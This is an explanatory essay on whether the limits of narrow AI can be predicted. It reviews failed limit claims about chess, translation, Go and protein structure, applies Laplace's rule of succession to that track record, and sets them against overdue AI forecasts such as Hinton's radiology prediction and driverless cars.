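# Can the limits of narrow AI be known in advance?

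## What narrow AI is, and what it means to predict its limits

Narrow artificial intelligence, or narrow AI, is software that its developers built or trained for one task or one bounded field. A standard example is AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that only plays the board game Go. General AI is a single system that handles tasks across many fields. The chatbot ChatGPT, for example, can translate a letter, write a short program and answer a question about tax. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is general AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work.

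For decades, many people have predicted that AI, or some kind of AI, would not do a specific task or pass a specific level. Such a prediction is called a limit claim. Many limit claims have failed, including those about Go, which raises the question of whether anyone can know the limits of narrow AI in advance. The answer matters in practice because one proposal for managing AI is to develop narrow systems until their gains diminish and only then consider general ones.

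### A boundary of degree

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, define a system's generality as the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance. They classify systems as narrow if they do a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks", and as general if they do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

Two categories, narrow and general, are probably too few. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that generality comes in degrees and propose a scale from G.0 to G.5. A system at G.1 masters one task, such as a single game, but cannot transfer that skill even to closely related tasks. At G.2 it masters a family of related tasks, at G.3 it works across several different domains, at G.4 across most domains of human thought, and at G.5 across all of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel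 place AlphaGo at G.1, a Waymo self-driving car at G.2, and ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3. The car plans routes, avoids obstacles and obeys traffic rules, so whether it counts as narrow depends on whether we treat driving as one task or several.

*Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) gives a rough practical test for whether a system is narrow. If the context or specification of the task changes a little, people typically have to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system before it does well again.

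Lawmakers need a more precise definition than this, but the one they have adopted in Europe is still imprecise. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The law firm Freshfields points out that this criterion is only indicative. A large model that only transcribes speech falls outside the category, and a smaller model with broad competence may fall inside it. Any policy that treats narrow and general AI differently would face disputed cases like these, although a Go program is clearly narrow and a chatbot that also writes code is clearly general.

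### Four kinds of limit claim

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. The sentence "computers will not play strong Go" can mean at least four things, even if "strong" is defined as good enough to beat the best human players. Different evidence would refute each meaning.

A prediction that narrow AI cannot do something may mean that no machine will ever do it. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, one of the builders of the IBM chess computer Deep Blue, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that critics had predicted no machine would ever play Go at the top level. A single machine can refute such a prediction, whatever its method and whenever it arrives. AlphaGo did so in March 2016 when it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading professionals. If every Go program had stayed weak for another two centuries, the prediction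 would still have been unproven, because a later machine could have refuted it.

The sentence may instead mean that computers will not play strong Go by some particular method. In The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), the Go programmer David Fotland called brute-force searching "completely and utterly worthless" for the game. Brute force means working through the possible moves, the replies to them and so on, then scoring the final positions with a fairly simple formula. Only a champion program that worked this way would prove Fotland wrong, and AlphaGo worked differently. Silver and Hassabis explain in *AlphaGo* (2016) that the program used one neural network to pick out the few moves worth considering and another to estimate who was winning from a given position, so it did not have to play every line to the end. Deep Blue had searched thousands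 of times more positions in its chess games than AlphaGo did in Go. Silver and Hassabis agreed with Fotland that traditional brute force had no chance in Go.

A claim about what a method can do is clear only if the method is described precisely. AlphaGo searched a tree of possible moves, so a critic who had ruled out all tree search, rather than only exhaustive search, would have been wrong. Hsu predicted that a machine built on brute force would reach world-champion level at Go within ten years, and was right about the date but wrong about the method.

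A third reading is that computers will not play strong Go before some date. A success before that date refutes the claim, and reaching the date without one confirms it, so this is the only reading that is sure to be settled eventually. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it "may be a hundred years" before a computer beat humans at the game. Strictly speaking, the "may" protects the forecast from refutation, and similar hedges make many date claims hard to score. Date claims also need a definition of strong play. According to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*, AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, Lee Sedol five months later, and Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, in May 2017. Whether a forecast of "not before 2017" was right depends on which of these matches counts.

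Finally, the sentence may mean that computers will not play strong Go without general intelligence. Douglas Hofstadter made the corresponding claim about chess in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes Hofstadter's speculation that programs able to beat anyone at chess would be "programs of general intelligence", not just chess programs, and might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry. Refuting such a claim requires a system that does the task and is plainly not general. Deep Blue was such a system for chess, and AlphaGo was one for Go.

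Researchers call tasks that supposedly need general intelligence "AI-complete". The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with the NP-complete problems of complexity theory, where an efficient method for any one problem would yield an efficient method for all the rest. According to LessWrong's *AI-complete*, a task is AI-complete if solving it is equivalent to creating AGI, and machine translation was a common example. The analogy is loose, because mathematicians have proved the equivalence for NP-complete problems, whereas people mostly use "AI-complete" to mean that a task seems very hard.

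Translation also shows how an AI-complete claim can fail while a weaker version of it remains open. ChatGPT-3.5 could translate but was far from matching people across all cognitive work, so translation did not require AGI. But ChatGPT-3.5 was not a narrow system either, so good translation may still take more breadth than a system built only for translation can have. Testing that would mean looking at how well dedicated translation systems do.

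Of these four readings, "never" implies the other three. If no machine will ever play strong Go, then none will do so by brute force, before 2100, or without general intelligence. A success that refutes any of these narrower claims therefore also refutes "never". But a success can refute "never" without refuting every narrower claim, and retellings of the Go story tend to get this wrong. AlphaGo's victory refuted "never", the long dates and the need for general intelligence, but not Fotland's remark about brute force.

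### Performance and reach

Claims about the limits of narrow AI also differ in whether they concern performance, meaning how well a system does its own task, or reach, meaning how many tasks people can build narrow systems for. Reach is easy to confuse with generality, which is a property of a single system rather than of the whole collection. A thousand programs that each did a different job, and only that job, would together have considerable reach, but none of them would be general.

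Hsu recalled in IEEE Spectrum that many people accepted Deep Blue's win over the world champion Garry Kasparov but replied that its makers had tailored their methods to one narrowly defined problem. Their objection was to the system's reach rather than its performance. AlphaGo's later win raised performance at Go to champion level, but it added only one task to the list of things narrow systems can do.

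Performance is usually easier to measure than reach. DeepMind tested AlphaGo against other leading Go programs, and it won all but one of 500 games. Reach can't be measured this way because nobody has a full list of tasks, and if no narrow system exists for some task, that may only mean that no one has tried to build one.

Instead, we have opinions. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and received 164 complete responses. They asked when AI systems would collectively be able to do a given share of the tasks that people are paid to do, at or above the level of a typical person, and treated the answers as forecasts for narrow AI. The median respondent put even odds on 50% of tasks within 10 years, 90% within 25 years and 99% within 50 years. For a single broadly capable system, the medians were 32.5 years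 for 90% of tasks, 7.5 years later than for narrow AI, and 50 years for 99%, the same as for narrow AI. Respondents may have believed that the last few tasks are as hard for specialised systems as for a general one, but the survey did not ask for reasons. Fifteen respondents gave answers of more than 5,000 years for the 99% scenarios, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted as "never".

### Human level as a landmark

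Both kinds of claim tend to use human ability as the threshold that AI will or will not pass. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) call human capabilities a key reference point. They propose testing systems on ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and reporting what share of a sample of adults each system outperforms. Such a score is useful because it is easy to interpret and relevant to what a system could do in a workplace.

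Progress need not slow down or stop at that mark. Burnell and colleagues' scale cannot measure further improvement once a system outperforms everyone in the sample, but that is a limit of the scale. Morris and colleagues include a "superhuman" level above their other levels, and *Generative AI vs. AGI* says humans are quite unlikely to have the highest general intelligence possible.

AlphaGo's training shows how a system can pass human skill without meeting any obstacle at that level. DeepMind first trained a network on 30 million moves from human experts' games, until it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time. If training had stopped there, human skill might well have acted as something like a ceiling. DeepMind then had the program play thousands of games against versions of itself and reinforced the moves that led to wins. This stage rewarded wins whether or not a person would have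 found the moves, so nothing in the training signal marked the point where human skill ends.

Go still has a limit. The board is finite and the rules are fixed, so each position has a best result that a player can force, and no player can do better than that against a perfect opponent. The game sets this limit, and we can learn little about where it is from the strength of the best human players.

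### What "known in advance" could mean

People who say they know a limit in advance may be relying on proof, measurement, extrapolation or judgment, which are very different grounds.

A proof derives the limit from stated premises and is only as good as those premises. The 1997 case against brute force in Go was close to a proof. A player has on average about 200 legal moves in Go and about 35 in chess, so the tree of possible continuations grows much faster in Go. A search fourteen moves ahead would have to examine some 10^16 possibilities, even after discarding the less useful branches. Deep Blue examined 2 × 10^8 positions a second, so it would have needed 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about a year and a half, for a single move. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the machine's speed and how it discards branches. Hsu later argued that better pruning could cut the effective number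 of choices per move to roughly its fourth root, which for 200 is less than four. The calculation did not apply to AlphaGo, which was designed to search differently.

Measurement can identify limits that come from the task or the data. If the information available to a system does not determine the answer, any predictor will make some error, and researchers can sometimes estimate how much before anyone builds the predictor.

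Extrapolation carries a trend forward. It can be a sound guide to the near future without showing where the trend will end. In computer chess, measurements showed that each additional move of look-ahead raised a brute-force program's strength by 200 to 300 rating points, and Hsu wondered whether this would continue up to world-champion level, at about 2900. Hsu found that it partly did, but that better scoring of positions and more selective search also contributed.

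Predictions rest on expert judgement when there is no proof, measurement or trend to go on. Hut's estimate of a hundred years was a judgement, and so are the survey figures on reach. Such judgements can be well informed, but outsiders cannot check the reasoning and can only look at how earlier judgements turned out.

### What a failed claim shows

When a claim about a limit fails, the failure shows that either the person who made it or their grounds for it were unreliable. It does not show that no limit exists or that the limit is far away. AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol discredited the forecast that such a win would take a century, but it did not change the ceiling set by perfect play or show how close AlphaGo had come to it.

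Suppose an expert asserts that narrow AI will not progress beyond some level. How far this should move a listener depends on how many times more likely the expert would be to say so if it were true than if it were false. If experts would make such assertions just as readily in both cases, the assertion is no evidence, and a listener who discovers this should return to whatever they believed before hearing it. For most people, that will be considerable uncertainty about where the limit lies, not confidence that there is none.

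Failed claims about limits support the conclusion that limits generally lie further off than experts say only if experts announce limits more readily when none is near than when one is. That may be true, but a list of failed claims cannot establish it alone. One would also have to count the limit claims that held and the times experts promised an achievement that did not arrive.

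## The view that limits cannot be known, because predicted barriers kept falling

People who believe that nobody can know the limits of AI in advance usually argue from history. Specialists have declared a task out of reach, given detailed reasons, and then seen a machine do it. The best-known cases are chess, machine translation, Go and protein structure. In several of these, the prediction failed even though much of the reasoning behind it was sound.

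### Dreyfus on chess

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the American research institute RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the field was nowhere near this and was using the wrong methods.

Dreyfus's argument starts from a record of a chess player thinking aloud. The player notices that one of the opponent's rooks is undefended, which Dreyfus called "zeroing in", then works through the moves that might win it, which he called "counting out". Computers could count out, but the number of continuations grows exponentially with the number of moves they look ahead, so a program has to ignore most of them. Every rule of thumb programmers had tried either threw away good moves or risked leaving too many to examine. People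 seemed to manage without such rules. Simon and his colleagues estimated that a player considers fewer than 100 positions before moving, and Dreyfus concluded that players do not find the rook by a fast unconscious search, but take in the whole board in some other way, which nobody knew how to program.

Dreyfus also doubted that a program could define the terms it would need. In chess, whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead, and whether a forced mate is possible, and some of these depend in turn on whether other pieces are in danger. He argued that a program with a crude definition of danger would play badly and one with a complete definition would get stuck in a loop, whereas a human player makes the idea only as precise as the position requires.

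Dreyfus allowed that a machine could in principle calculate a finite game like chess to the end, so the obstacle was practical. But the paper puts chess and Go in a class of activities that digital computers could handle only to a small extent, and concludes that "the boundary is near".

For some years the evidence favoured Dreyfus. A chess program by Simon and two colleagues lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in 1960, and Simon's deadline passed in 1967 without a computer champion. But that year Dreyfus lost a game to MacHack, which Richard Greenblatt and Donald Eastlake had developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, this win made the program notorious.

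Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, admitted the defeat but called the loser "a rank amateur". In a note, Dreyfus denied that the 1965 paper had said computers would never play amateur chess. It had said that no program could yet do so, which was true. Dreyfus was still pessimistic about what would come next. MacHack had lost all its tournament games in the previous two years and seemed to have reached "a point of saturation", which Dreyfus thought was to be expected. Dreyfus described games like chess as reproducible in principle "but in fact intractable", but also said that how far rules of thumb could take a program was an empirical question.

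Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 32 years after the RAND paper and 25 years after the book. It won mostly by counting out possible moves. Each extra move of look-ahead in chess multiplies the work by about six, even with good pruning. That would be a severe obstacle at a fixed computer speed, but computer speed also grew exponentially, so programs could look one move further, and gain strength, every few years. Dreyfus was right that people and machines played chess differently and that the programs of the 1960s were poor, but he wrongly inferred that a machine without the human way of seeing the board would stay weak.

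People inside the field did not do much better. Simon was thirty years out on the date, and he expected selective search, rather than brute force, to bring computers level with people. A posting to an academic mailing list, *Deep Blue and human intelligence*, quotes a newspaper report in which he admitted his mistake about the method. The AI researcher Drew McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, recalled telling students in 1996, the year before Deep Blue won, that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players.

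In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) rate Dreyfus's work as very prescient and more accurate than the forecasts of the field's founders. An online version of their discussion, *AI prediction case study 2*, adds that Dreyfus pushed good observations to extremes and did not foresee that researchers would develop new methods. It also dismisses the later denials, on the ground that the 1965 paper strongly suggests a bound on progress. That seems a fair reading of the whole paper, though Dreyfus was right about the sentence on amateur chess.

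### Bar-Hillel on translation

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel made a simpler argument in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), based on the sentence "The box was in the pen." In the example, a boy called John has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and many languages use different words for the two. Any competent reader chooses the enclosure at once, but Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same.

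The usual answer at the time was to look at more context. In 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested that a machine could settle the meaning of a word by examining enough words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for readers who already understand the text. They can tell which meaning of "pen" is intended because they know that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens. An author has no reason to write that down, so a program could read the whole book without finding it.

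Bar-Hillel's colleagues then proposed giving the machine the knowledge by supplying it with "a universal encyclopedia", an idea Bar-Hillel called "utterly chimerical". The difficulty is that people know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them instead of storing them all, and Bar-Hillel knew of no serious proposal for making a machine infer the right ones at the right moment.

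Bar-Hillel conceded that sentences of this kind might be rare in scientific texts, and that a whole article might contain none. But as long as some occurred, machine translation would need a human editor to match the quality of a qualified translator. He also warned that the last 20% of a problem would take many times the effort of the first 80%, and that a few per cent would never be solved.

In the late 1980s researchers at IBM began to build translation systems from statistics on large collections of translated text, and in the mid-2010s neural networks replaced these. Large language models then learned to predict the next word across enormous amounts of ordinary writing. Facts about the sizes of boxes and playpens help with that prediction, so the models learn many such facts without anyone compiling the encyclopedia. Chatbots built on these models easily choose the right meaning of "pen".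 Bar-Hillel was right that the machine needed knowledge from outside the passage, but wrong that it could not get any. His demonstration was an appendix to a longer survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, which has a section criticising the "Overestimation of Statistics and the 'Empirical Approach'", although statistical methods later succeeded.

Translation improved gradually, so it is hard to say exactly when the claim failed, but it took more than half a century. Bar-Hillel was wrong about every imaginable program, but probably right in his separate claim about "the foreseeable future", since nobody in 1960 could have foreseen 2015 in any useful sense. Time's *Translation Trouble* reported that he had also given up all hope of an acceptable machine translation of real literature, which would need cultural and artistic abilities that nobody could build into a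 machine. That claim is harder to judge, because whether a translated novel is acceptable depends a good deal on the reader.

### A century for Go

In 1997, Piet Hut predicted that computers would take a century to master Go, both because the tree of possible moves was enormous and because programmers did not know how to judge a position once a search had reached it.

A rough judgement of a chess position is easy to program. According to the New York Times article that quoted Hut, a program can count a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, then adjust for where the pieces stand. This doesn't work in Go, because all the stones are identical. Counting each side's territory is little help either, since a single move can lead to the capture of a large structure. Experts sense whether a group of stones is "alive", meaning safe from capture, or "dead". David Fotland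 had tried to put such knowledge into a program, which recognised about 1,100 patterns and used some 200 strategic ideas. It was among the best in the world, but Hut still thought that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat any existing program after a few months of study.

A Taiwanese foundation's offer of $1.4 million for a program that could beat a human champion had not produced one either. The offer was due to expire in 2000, and the newspaper reported that Go programmers were hoping for an extension of another century or two. As late as May 2014, Hot Air's *The mystery of Go, the ancient game that computers still can't win* (2014) described expert-level play as one of AI's greatest unsolved riddles.

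AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, less than nineteen years after Hut's remark and less than two after that article. According to Wikipedia, Lee was the first professional of the highest rank to play a computer without a handicap. AlphaGo's networks had learned to judge positions, so DeepMind did not need anyone to put an expert's sense of life and death into words.

The experts of 1997 described fairly well what Go programs lacked. They said that a program would need to recognise subtle patterns and have something like intuition, and AlphaGo's networks arguably gave it both. Dreyfus had said something similar in 1972, writing that chess programs needed something like the master's way of seeing promising and threatening areas on the board. He found it hard to see how a digital computer, which works in discrete steps, could provide this. Digital computers later did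 so by running large neural networks.

### Protein structure

The doubts about predicting protein structure were more diffuse, so it is harder to name one person whose claim failed. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, and finding it in the laboratory can take months or years. Biologists had long hoped to calculate the shape from the sequence of amino acids alone.

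There were good reasons to expect predicting a protein's shape to be very hard. In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a typical protein chain could take up so many shapes that trying them one by one would take longer than the age of the universe. Real proteins fold quickly, so he concluded that something must guide them to their shape. But a programmer could not try every shape either. In 1993 Ron Unger and John Moult proved that, in a simplified model, finding the fold with the lowest energy is NP-hard, which puts it in a class of problems for which nobody had a method that is fast in every case.

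A year later Moult helped start CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a prediction puts close to their true positions. Moult has suggested that a score of about 90 is comparable with laboratory results. On the hardest proteins, the best team's median score was about 40 in 2016, and DeepMind's first AlphaFold raised it to nearly 60 in 2018. At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median of 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 on all the proteins in the contest.

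This was 51 years after Levinthal's argument and 27 after the proof. AlphaFold 2 predicted a protein's shape from data instead of searching for the shape with the lowest energy. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 known structures, and for each new protein it also used the sequences of related proteins from other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to change together over evolution, they are probably close together in the folded protein, and clues like this greatly narrow down the possible shapes. Unger and Moult's proof is still correct, but it concerns the worst case over all possible chains, while biologists want the shapes of the chains that evolution has produced.

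AlphaFold 2's success is weaker evidence about failed limit claims than the other three cases because it does not refute a definite forecast by a named expert. It does show that a strong argument about difficulty may not apply to the problem people care about.

### Arguing from the methods of the day

In all these cases, people found a real weakness in the available methods and drew a conclusion about the task. They reasoned roughly that the methods could succeed only by doing X, and that X was not feasible, so the task was not feasible. For Bar-Hillel, X was writing down everything a reader knows. For Go, it was putting an expert's feel for a position into rules, and for proteins, it was searching an astronomical number of shapes. The conclusion follows only if every possible method has to do X, and none of the arguments established that. In each case a new method later appeared that did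 not need X, so the argument no longer supported the claim.

Chess fits this pattern less well because the basic idea behind Deep Blue, counting out possible moves, was old, although its chips, search techniques and scoring were much better than those of the programs Dreyfus had criticised. The false assumption here was about how far a known method could go with far more computing power.

Such assumptions are hard to check because showing that no method can do a task requires a claim about methods nobody has invented. Anyone who could have explained in 1997 how a network would learn to judge Go positions would have been well on the way to building one. Expertise does not help much, because experts know the existing methods and their defects best. It may even hurt, since an expert who has watched ten approaches fail has a vivid sense of the difficulty but cannot picture as clearly an eleventh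 approach that does not exist yet.

This seems to be the best argument for the view that limits cannot be known, because it explains why past predictions failed instead of only expecting the failures to continue. But it applies only to claims that rest on the weaknesses of current methods. A claim that rests on the task itself, for instance that the available data do not determine the answer, does not depend on what people will invent. The argument also does not show that a better method will be found, because if we cannot survey methods that nobody has invented, we cannot know that one of them works.

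### The induction in numbers

The argument from the track record alone can be made precise. If someone collects eight claims about limits and finds that all eight failed, how likely is the next one to fail?

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a standard answer to questions of this form. If something has happened s times in n trials, and we had no idea beforehand how often it happens, the probability that it happens next time is

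(s + 1) / (n + 2).

With eight failures in eight claims this is 9/10. The four cases above, if we count the protein one, would give 5/6.

To derive the rule, let p be the unknown share of limit claims that fail in the long run. At the start, we treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance of eight failures in a row is p⁸, so such a run makes high values of p much more credible than low ones. The updated probability density is 9p⁸, and its mean is 9/10.

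Under the same assumptions that give the next claim a 9/10 probability of failing, the probability that the next m claims all fail is 9/(9 + m). That is one half for the next nine claims and 9% for the next 91. Someone who accepts Laplace's rule should therefore distrust the next limit claim but expect that one will eventually hold, so the rule does not support the conclusion that AI has no limits.

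The figure of 9/10 depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the next claim resembles the earlier ones. Armstrong and colleagues call grouping cases and projecting their common trend "the outside view", and they note that people rarely justify the grouping. They also point out that impossibility results are predictions too. The law of conservation of energy implies that no perpetual motion machine will ever work, and no inventor has refuted it. If we grouped claims about AI's limits with claims like that one, we would start out expecting most of them to hold. Someone who began as if ten such claims had already held, and then saw the same eight failures, would put the probability that the next claim fails at 9/20.

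The rule also treats each claim as a separate trial, but one event often refutes several claims. Deep Blue's victory refuted Dreyfus's pessimism about chess, McDermott's forecast, and Douglas Hofstadter's speculation that a chess champion would need general intelligence. If only three such events refuted eight claims, counting three trials would be more reasonable, and the answer would fall to 4/5.

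A more serious problem is that events can refute a "never" claim but cannot confirm one. True claims stay open indefinitely, so any list of settled "never" claims will contain only failures, even if most such claims are true. We could instead count a claim as holding if it has survived for, say, 25 years, but the result depends heavily on the period chosen. In 1990, Dreyfus's doubts about chess (25 years old) and Bar-Hillel's demonstration (30 years old) would both have counted as successes. People may also be more likely to remember claims that failed.

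So we should not take 9/10 at face value. The record does support a rougher conclusion: if the only argument that AI will never do a task is that today's methods cannot, we should expect the claim to prove false eventually. The record is a much weaker guide to when that will happen. The barrier in Go fell within two decades of Hut's remark, while the one in translation took more than five. For most practical purposes, a barrier that lasts fifty years is a limit during that time, even if it eventually falls.

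### The Capability Caution principle

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published 23 principles for AI that came out of a conference at Asilomar in California. One of them, the Capability Caution principle, states that because there is no consensus, we should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities".

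In *How Smart Can AI Get?*, Conn (2017) asked several researchers about this view. They all broadly agreed with it, but for different reasons. Stefano Ermon of Stanford argued that people a hundred years ago could hardly have imagined the present, so we should be equally careful about predicting the future. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville argued that people who work on AI safety should assume AI will become as capable as possible, just as cryptographers design for the worst case. If that assumption turns out to be wrong, Yampolskiy said, "we will still be in great shape."

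Two researchers at IBM were more interested in the benefits. Guruduth Banavar described intelligence as processing information in order to predict and adapt, and thought it entirely possible that machines could do this. He also did not want artificial limits on how advanced AI could become, but that is a preference and gives no evidence about where the limits are. Francesca Rossi saw no upper limit on what people and AI could do together, which goes further than the principle does.

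Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with the principle, on the grounds that a scientist should not make strong or unjustified assumptions about anything. But it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman general AI was an immediate danger, which would distract people from nearer problems such as job losses and terrorists who misuse AI. The principle's wording includes no claim about timing. Weld's worry is still relevant to Yampolskiy's argument, because preparing for the worst case takes money and attention that could go elsewhere. If the worst case never comes, little is lost if the preparation took few resources, but we may be worse off if it crowded out work on more pressing problems.

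Conn's summary, that it is safer to assume there are no upper limits until we have concrete evidence, is stronger than the principle itself. The principle is to avoid strong assumptions about upper limits, and "there are no upper limits" is one. Someone who follows the principle as written gives some probability to a low ceiling, some to a high one, and some to there being no ceiling that matters. Nothing in the histories of chess, translation, Go or proteins justifies giving all the probability to the last possibility, as someone who asserts that there are no limits does.

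Conn may have been recommending an assumption for planning rather than a belief. Engineers routinely make such assumptions, as when they design a bridge to withstand a flood they do not expect. But which assumption is cautious depends on the decision. For someone designing safeguards against a dangerous system, the worst case is that AI becomes extremely capable, so it makes sense to plan as though nothing will stop it. A government deciding whether to keep training doctors faces a different worst case, in which AI stalls before it can replace them, so it would be reckless to assume that AI has no upper limits.

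## The view that AI falls short of predictions as often as it exceeds them

Researchers and companies have promised many AI achievements that arrived decades late or have not arrived yet. If such promises fail about as often as claims about what AI cannot do, the record is mainly evidence that people forecast AI badly. It gives little reason to think that AI's limits usually lie further off than experts say.

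### Simon's four predictions

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be chess champion, would discover and prove an important theorem, and would compose music of considerable aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. *What AI Still Can't Do*, the abstract of a 2021 talk, notes that the chess prediction took four times as long as Simon had allowed and describes the other three as "nowhere near".

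That judgement was out of date for the theorem within five years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems, in October 2026, 59 years after Simon's deadline. A lenient judge might accept 1996, when a program settled the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. The music prediction is harder to date, because Simon said that critics would accept the music but not which critics or how many. The prediction about psychology still looks false, although it depends more on how psychologists choose to work than on what computers can do.

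So a skeptic in 1957 would have been right to call Simon's dates absurd, but wrong about at least two of his predictions if they had said that computers would never do these things. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) cites the futurist Roy Amara's adage that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. If that is true of AI, its history of broken promises is compatible with its history of passing supposed limits.

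### Radiologists and driverless cars

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that demand for radiologists is growing fast and that their average salary was $571,000 in 2025. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) adds that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technicians. This shortage is weaker evidence, because technicians mostly operate the scanners and Hinton was talking about the doctors who interpret the images.

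Salaries and vacancies don't measure how well software reads a scan, and Hinton was less wrong about that. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes systems that detect abnormalities, measure tumours, put urgent scans first and sometimes draft an interpretation. But someone still has to check the output. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz of Stanford says detection tools can even slow radiologists down, since they have to work out which detections are false. Hinton seems to have generalised too quickly from one task to a whole job. In the terms used earlier, he expected good performance at reading images to bring more reach than it did.

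Driverless cars have also arrived late, and in a reduced form. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, recalls that the phrase originally meant a car with no driver, either on board or remote, and that people imagined families owning them. In the United States, driverless cars are mainly taxis. Waymo, the leader, operated in five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. Its rival Cruise suspended operations in late 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors closed it the following year.

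Waymo's cars also get more human help than passengers may realise. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm. The requests came in faster than staff could answer, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 for small jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Waymo pulled back from freeway driving in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

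The enthusiasts' dates were wrong in both cases, but that doesn't mean either technology has reached a limit. Chess programs hadn't reached one when they missed Simon's deadline in 1967.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Single cases like these are easy to pick to suit an argument, so it helps to look at larger collections. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI that could match people. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the year by which the forecaster gave a 50% chance. Some forecasts were for only partial AI or for superintelligent AI, and he left those dates unchanged because the two kinds were about equally common.

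The resulting dates often differed by fifty years. Just over a third of the forecasts (34 of 95) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. It did not hold up, since only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a forecast rested on "expert authority", so Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, among others, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title. Armstrong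 then sorted the forecasters by expertise. Of those working on AGI, 54% had put AGI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The samples are small, but the groups seem to differ. The later study by Armstrong and colleagues repeats the mistaken result, so readers may still come across it.

By 2012, the dates in 15 of the forecasts had passed, and all 15 forecasts had failed. No other result was possible, because human-level AI did not yet exist and so no forecast of its arrival could have been confirmed. The list of failed dates is therefore as one-sided as the list of failed "never" claims, and neither list can be used to calculate a failure rate.

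Such a database may also overrepresent some groups of forecasters. Muehlhauser (2016), in a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined 65 individual forecasts from the same collection and found that about 70% came from three groups: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. A search through other social circles might have found quite different forecasts.

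Muehlhauser also concluded that people exaggerate the early hype. A 1970 article in Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and his denial is believable because the article has many other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Some early researchers were optimistic, as Simon's talk shows, but others were not. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level systems within 20 years, while 42% thought they would take more than 50.

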